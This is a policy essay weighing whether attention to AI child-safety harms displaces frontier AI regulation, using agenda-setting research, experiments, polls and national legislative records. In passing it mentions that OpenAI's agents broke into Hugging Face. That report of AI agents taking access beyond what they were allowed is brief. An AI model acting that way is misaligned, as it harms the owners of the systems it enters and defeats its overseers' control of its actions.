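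### The four records compared

| Place | Rule on chatbots, sexual images or children | Status in early December 2026 | Frontier rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Criminal ban on making or supplying nudification tools | Enacted April 2026 | Promised in 2024; no bill |
| United Kingdom | Stand-alone chatbots must assess and reduce illegal content | Consultation until 26 January 2027 | As above |
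| United Kingdom | No social media accounts for under-16s | Before Parliament; due to start 26 May 2027 | As above |
| European Union | Ban on AI that makes sexual images without consent | Compliance date 2 December 2026 | In force since August 2025; enforceable since August 2026 |
| Australia | Age checks to keep sexual and self-harm material from minors | In force since 9 March 2026 | Mandatory guardrails dropped in December 2025 |
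| China | Protections for minors using human-like AI | In force since 15 July 2026 | No close equivalent |

The EU did not weaken its duties on powerful models when it took up Grok, even though it was already rewriting the AI Act. This suggests that action on present harms does not generally push out frontier rules. The EU had the advantage of legislating early. Its frontier rules would stay in place unless someone gathered the votes to remove them, while supporters of such rules in Britain and Australia still had to find a majority and a minister willing to act. The EU also has a much larger market, so companies would lose more by withholding their models from it.

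The timing supports the same conclusion. The international summits that began at Bletchley had already moved away from safety by February 2025, when France held the third as the "AI Action Summit". CSIS also cites Britain's decision to rename its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Both changes came months before the Raine lawsuit and almost a year before the Grok scandal. Fear of losing investment explains Australia's retreat better than competition from children's rules does, and fear of losing access to American models better explains Britain's refusal in December 2026.

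## Does concern about one AI risk crowd out concern about another?

The displacement argument holds only if three claims are true: legislators and voters can take only a few problems seriously at once, child safety has taken attention that would otherwise have gone to frontier models, and frontier rules have failed or come out weaker as a result. The evidence for the first claim is fairly strong, especially for the leaders of Congress, but the evidence for the other two is much weaker.

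Critics of the AI industry made nearly the same argument in reverse in 2023, complaining that talk of extinction distracted people from present harms such as bias and misinformation. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, broke that complaint into premises and found it largely unsupported. They asked whether each supposed effect of the talk about extinction existed, whether the talk had caused it, and whether it distracted anyone from present harms. They cited Governor Newsom, who signed bills on deepfakes in 2024 and vetoed SB 1047, a bill on frontier AI. His decisions show that concern about catastrophic risk didn't stop him from acting on present harms. But he cited his narrower bills when he vetoed SB 1047, so his decisions are less reassuring about whether attention to present harms crowds out action on catastrophic risk.

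Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for AI safety, so he has a stake in the answer. But the article concedes some real trade-offs. For example, removing bias from training data may do nothing to reduce existential risk, and staff cannot spend the same hours on both.

### How limited is attention?

*Issue Competition and Attention Distraction* (Zhu, 1992) called the public agenda "zero-sum", meaning that one issue gains attention only when another loses it. A network newscast had about 22 minutes for 12 to 15 stories. People named no more than four or five important problems on average, even when pollsters let them name as many as they liked.

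Zhu tested the theory on the federal budget deficit, the Gulf War and the recession over 48 weeks in 1990 and 1991. He compared news coverage with polls on the country's most important problem. Coverage of the deficit drew concern away from the war, and vice versa. But news about either increased concern about the recession, probably because reporters often discussed how the war or the deficit would affect the economy.

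Zhu concluded that four of the six relationships he tested were competitive, but two of those four were not statistically significant. His measure also biased the results towards competition, because in a poll on the most important problem, one answer usually gains only when others lose. He and a colleague later studied about 60 years of the American public agenda and again found that competition prevailed, according to *Peng and Zhu (2022) Unleashed an Agenda-setting Theory 3.0* (2022), a note from his research centre, CCR.

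Applied to AI, the theory predicts that a month of headlines about chatbots and suicide will reduce the number of people who name runaway AI as their main worry. The recession result suggests that the headlines could increase that number instead if reporters connect the two dangers. Zhu cites research that found coverage of AIDS, cancer and sexually transmitted diseases to be either independent or mutually reinforcing. Reporters can easily connect the AI risks because both involve OpenAI, which bereaved families are suing and whose agents broke into Hugging Face. But attention is also limited within a single story. Jang and Park's *Redirecting the Focus of the Agenda* found that after the 2014 Sewol ferry disaster in South Korea, attention to one target of blame displaced attention to another.

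Legislatures can handle more subjects at once than a newscast can because they divide the work. The political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones argued in 1993 that this division helps explain why policies barely change for years and then change suddenly. Specialists and committees make small adjustments to policy on thousands of subjects at the same time, mostly out of public view. A few subjects become so prominent that the president and Congress as a whole take them up, but they can handle only one or a few at a time.

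Baumgartner, Jones and colleagues (2006), in *Essays on Policy Dynamics*, give the example of crime in the late 1960s. Press coverage, public concern and congressional hearings all rose together, each reinforcing the others. Congress passed a major crime law in 1968, and federal spending on crime and justice doubled in real terms between 1969 and 1972. The response to chatbots followed a similar course after the Raine lawsuit, though mostly in the states.

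On this theory, child safety and frontier risk should compete at the top of Congress but hardly at all in state committees, and that is roughly what happened. In the one documented case of direct competition, Senator Cruz canceled a committee vote on AI in 2026, while California and New York enacted both kinds of law in the same year.

### Whose attention did child safety take?

Even if attention is strictly limited, the attention given to child safety may have come from subjects other than frontier models. Suppose a committee holds 20 hearings a year, with two on frontier models, one on chatbots and 17 on other subjects. The next year, six of the 20 are on chatbots. If the five extra chatbot hearings replace hearings on all other subjects in proportion, frontier models lose about half a hearing (5 × 2/19 ≈ 0.53). They lose more, possibly both hearings, if the chairman fixes the number of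 AI hearings and takes all five from other AI subjects.

It is plausible that legislators have a fixed amount of attention for AI, because the same few senators and staff often handle both child safety and frontier models. But child safety could also have displaced other AI subjects, and the state bill counts suggest that it more likely displaced algorithmic discrimination than frontier models. Danny Weiss of Common Sense Media thinks that in Washington child safety took attention from economic competition. He told Transformer that it had "caused safety to become a conversation in AI", when people had previously talked only about beating China. If he is right, child safety made frontier rules easier to discuss. Weiss is an advocate describing the effect of his own cause, but his explanation fits a pattern that Baumgartner and colleagues found with nuclear power. Supporters had presented nuclear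 power as economic progress, and the specialists who controlled the policy began to lose control when opponents persuaded people to see it as a danger.

Thomas Birkland's work on "focusing events", such as natural disasters and industrial accidents, gives more support to the displacement argument. *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (Birkland 1998) found that most such events change which issues dominate their field, and that interest groups then often try to expand or contain the issue. This predicts that a chatbot death would push other AI subjects down the agenda and a frontier incident would push them back up, so any displacement might last only until the next shock. If the two subjects were simply changing places, chatbot lawmaking should have slowed when frontier risk returned to the agenda after Mythos and the break-in at Hugging Face, but it did not.

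### Hoes and Gilardi's experiments

The best experimental evidence on AI concerns the opposite claim, that stories about extinction distract people from present harms. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 participants: 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

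Each participant read five news headlines with short introductions, except those in a control group, who read nothing. One group read only about existential risks, another only about immediate risks, and a third only about benefits. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in writing would not affect the results. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. The later experiments also asked how likely those outcomes were within ten years and how much they would matter.

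The headlines about existential risk had a small but fairly consistent effect on concern about existential risk. On a scale from 1 to 5, they raised ratings of AI's capability to cause such harm by 0.28 points in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third, or 6 to 7 per cent of the scale. They did not consistently change views of immediate harms:

| What participants rated about immediate harms | Experiment | Scale | Effect of existential headlines | Adjusted p-value |
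|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them | First | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause them | Third | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Their impact if they happened | Second | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Their impact if they happened | Third | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |
| Their likelihood | Second | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Their likelihood | Third | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |

A p-value is the probability of seeing an effect at least this large if there were no real effect. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance and adjusted their p-values because testing many hypotheses makes false positives more likely. The only sign of distraction is the fall of 0.42 in the second experiment. Its p-value was just above the usual threshold of 0.05, and the larger third experiment did not reproduce the fall. The clearest effect on concern about immediate harms was an increase.

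These results don't show whether reading about immediate harms reduces concern about catastrophe. Participants already considered immediate harms much more likely than existential ones, and a strong concern may be harder to displace than a weak one. The experiments included a group that read only about immediate harms, whose responses could help answer the question, but the article's regression results cover only the existential headlines. The immediate harms it discusses are mainly bias, misinformation and job losses, not companion chatbots.

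Ratings also let people report high concern about every risk. A better test of displacement would show some participants stories about a teenager's death and then ask everyone to divide a fixed budget between protecting children and preventing catastrophes. And five headlines cannot reproduce the effect of a year of news. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as human, accepts that the experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals, but says they don't show what happens to institutional agendas, funding and regulators' attention, which matter more for whether a bill passes.

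### What the polls measure

Large majorities support rules on both child safety and AI risk more generally. Most of the figures below come from Point of View's *AI Threat to Children*, a reprint of an autumn 2025 National Review article that paraphrases the survey questions and gives no sample sizes. The British figure comes from Transformer, and the Utah figure comes from a Deseret News opinion piece that urged Republicans to pass the state's combined bill.

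| Pollster | Respondents | What they supported | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institute for Family Studies, September 2025 | Americans | Banning sexual chatbot conversations with minors | 91% |
| Institute for Family Studies, September 2025 | Americans | Congress putting children's protection before the industry's growth | 90% |
| Gallup, September 2025 | Americans | Putting AI safety first even if it slows innovation | 80% |
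| Future of Life Institute, September 2025 | Republicans | Limits on what AI is allowed to do | 82% |
| Institute for Family Studies, reported February 2026 | More than 500 Utah voters, in a national survey of 6,200 | Serious liability for companies if AI badly damages infrastructure or seriously harms people | Over 70% |
| Pollster not named, reported 2025 | British public | Safety checks before children can use AI products | 78% |

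The Utah question comes closest to catastrophic risk, though it also covers systems that seriously harm only one person. Its result is about 20 points below the figures on children, but the polls used different questions and different samples, so the gap does not measure how much more people care about children. A sample of about 500 also has a margin of error of roughly four points. The Institute for Family Studies campaigns for rules on AI and children, and the Future of Life Institute campaigns for AI safety, so the exact wording of the poll questions matters.

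Respondents to these questions never had to choose between protecting children and preventing a catastrophe. When a question did pose a trade-off, it was with innovation or the industry's growth. The polls therefore show that the public would accept both kinds of law, and give no reason to think support for one reduces support for the other.

But displacement could make an issue less important to people without reducing their support for action on it. Suppose 80 per cent of a senator's voters favour a frontier law and 80 per cent favour a chatbot law, but 1 per cent would change their vote over the frontier law and 10 per cent over the chatbot law. A poll would show equal support for the two laws, but the senator would risk losing ten times as many votes by ignoring the chatbot law as by ignoring the frontier law.

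Environmental polling shows that people can support a cause without ranking it among the biggest problems. Resources for the Future's *Environment an enduring concern* reviewed a decade of surveys and found that support for environmental protection had lasted, even though people had largely stopped mentioning pollution when asked to name the biggest problems. A politician would have needed both measures to judge how much support there was and how much pressure there was to act.

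In a Future of Life Institute poll, 70 per cent of Republicans called some oversight of AI companies extremely or very important, but people can say that about many issues at once. AI was rarely the main subject of the November 2026 campaigns, which suggests that neither child safety nor catastrophic risk decided many votes. If so, concern about child safety could not have drawn many votes away from catastrophic risk, and organised groups and individual legislators probably had more influence than public opinion on what happened with both issues.

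### Does lost attention mean lost law?

The political scientist John Kingdon argued that major change depends on a "window of opportunity". As Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) explain his theory, three things must happen at the same time: people pay close attention to a problem, a workable solution exists, and policymakers have the motive and the opportunity to adopt it. Most windows close before they lead to major change. Attention often moves on before anyone can write a solution from scratch, so advocates need to have one ready.

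A chatbot scandal could plausibly displace frontier legislation by drawing attention away from frontier models while legislators had a chance to act. Cruz's cancelled vote is the most likely example. But when senators returned to the frontier bill in September 2026, attention to catastrophic risk was probably higher than ever, and the talks still stalled because negotiators could not agree on who should run the tests. By contrast, California and New York enacted frontier laws in 2025 while chatbots filled the headlines. Legislators in both states had been working on the texts for months, and each governor had found an acceptable version.

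Kingdon's theory therefore explains the record better than a count of headlines would. Attention helps a bill that is ready to pass, but it can't settle a dispute about what the bill should do. It can also attract opponents, as Alex Bores found after sponsoring the RAISE Act. A less publicized bill might have provoked less resistance.

The kind of event also affects how much policy changes. In *After Disaster* (1997), Birkland contrasts the Exxon Valdez oil spill with the Three Mile Island nuclear accident. The spill caused visible damage, and public outrage ended fourteen years of deadlock in Congress over oil spill law. The nuclear accident had less tangible effects, happened when the politics of nuclear power were already polarised, and led to less concrete results.

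The deaths of Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine were closer to the oil spill in this respect, and the break-in at Hugging Face was closer to Three Mile Island. The break-in alarmed specialists and members of Congress but left no victims whom most voters could picture. Given Birkland's contrast, we would expect faster action on chatbots than on frontier models even if the two never competed for attention. The slower progress of frontier law is therefore weak evidence that one concern crowded out the other.

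### What a first law leaves behind

The economist Anthony Downs argued in 1972 that public attention to domestic problems often follows a cycle of five stages. First, a problem exists but gets little notice. Second, people discover it with alarm and expect to solve it quickly. Third, they realise how much the solution would cost. Fourth, interest gradually declines. In the last stage, few people think about the problem, although it still gets more attention than it did before its discovery.

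Public concern about chatbots seems to be in the alarm stage of Downs's issue-attention cycle. Most of the new state laws do not take effect until 2027, when adults will face more age checks and some teenagers will lose a service they like. The cycle predicts that enthusiasm will then fall, whatever happens to frontier models.

Institutions that governments build during a period of alarm can outlast it, because once a government has staff and a budget for a problem, it no longer needs persuading that the problem is its responsibility. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (Peters and Hogwood, 1985) recorded 2,071 occasions between 1933 and 1982 on which the US government created, replaced or abolished a federal body. It compared activity before and after the peak decade in five policy areas, including defence, welfare and transport. Activity was on average 66 per cent higher after the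 peak than before it.

Some of the increase may reflect the growth of the federal government. More important, the figures show that action on welfare leads to more action on welfare, but they don't show that it leads to action on transport. The data also show that several subjects can see heavy activity at once, since energy, health, justice and the environment all peaked in the 1970s. But a comparison by decade could hide fierce competition within a single session of Congress.

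A chatbot law can help a frontier law only if its benefits carry over from one subject to the other, which Kingdon called "spillover". Hudson's *Spill over* quotes the political scientist Nikolaos Zahariadis, who explains that this happens when advocates transfer a winning coalition from one issue to another. The clearest attempt at this so far is the September 2026 letter in which Common Sense Media and other children's groups asked for binding frontier rules, but the coalition has not yet won anything on frontier models.

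The opposite worry is that legislators will feel finished once they pass a first law. Sam Hiner of the Young People's Alliance fears this about weak chatbot laws, and Anton Leicht makes a similar complaint about age gates. Environmental law offers some support. According to the bookseller NHBS's description of a book on a quarter-century of polls, after a "swarm" of laws and court decisions Americans still wanted to protect the environment but no longer saw an urgent problem or wanted costly new measures. That is only a summary, and people may have felt less urgency because the laws had worked.

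Sunny Gandhi of Encode told National Review that senior members of Congress were eager to act on AI because they had watched the "cycle of social media". If passing a children's chatbot law makes them feel that they have made up for failing to regulate social media, they may be less eager to act on frontier models.

States have usually followed a first law with others. California and New York each passed a chatbot law in 2025 and a much stricter one in 2026. Utah had already passed pioneering laws on social media, smartphones and app stores, according to Deseret News, when its legislators took up AI. But all of these laws were about children and technology. Despite Utah's long record, its combined bill failed after the White House objected.

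The 2027 legislative sessions will provide a better test, because most states with companion chatbot laws have no frontier law. Frontier bills should do worse there than in politically similar states without a chatbot law if legislators feel they have already dealt with AI, and better if passing the first law left them with useful staff and allies.
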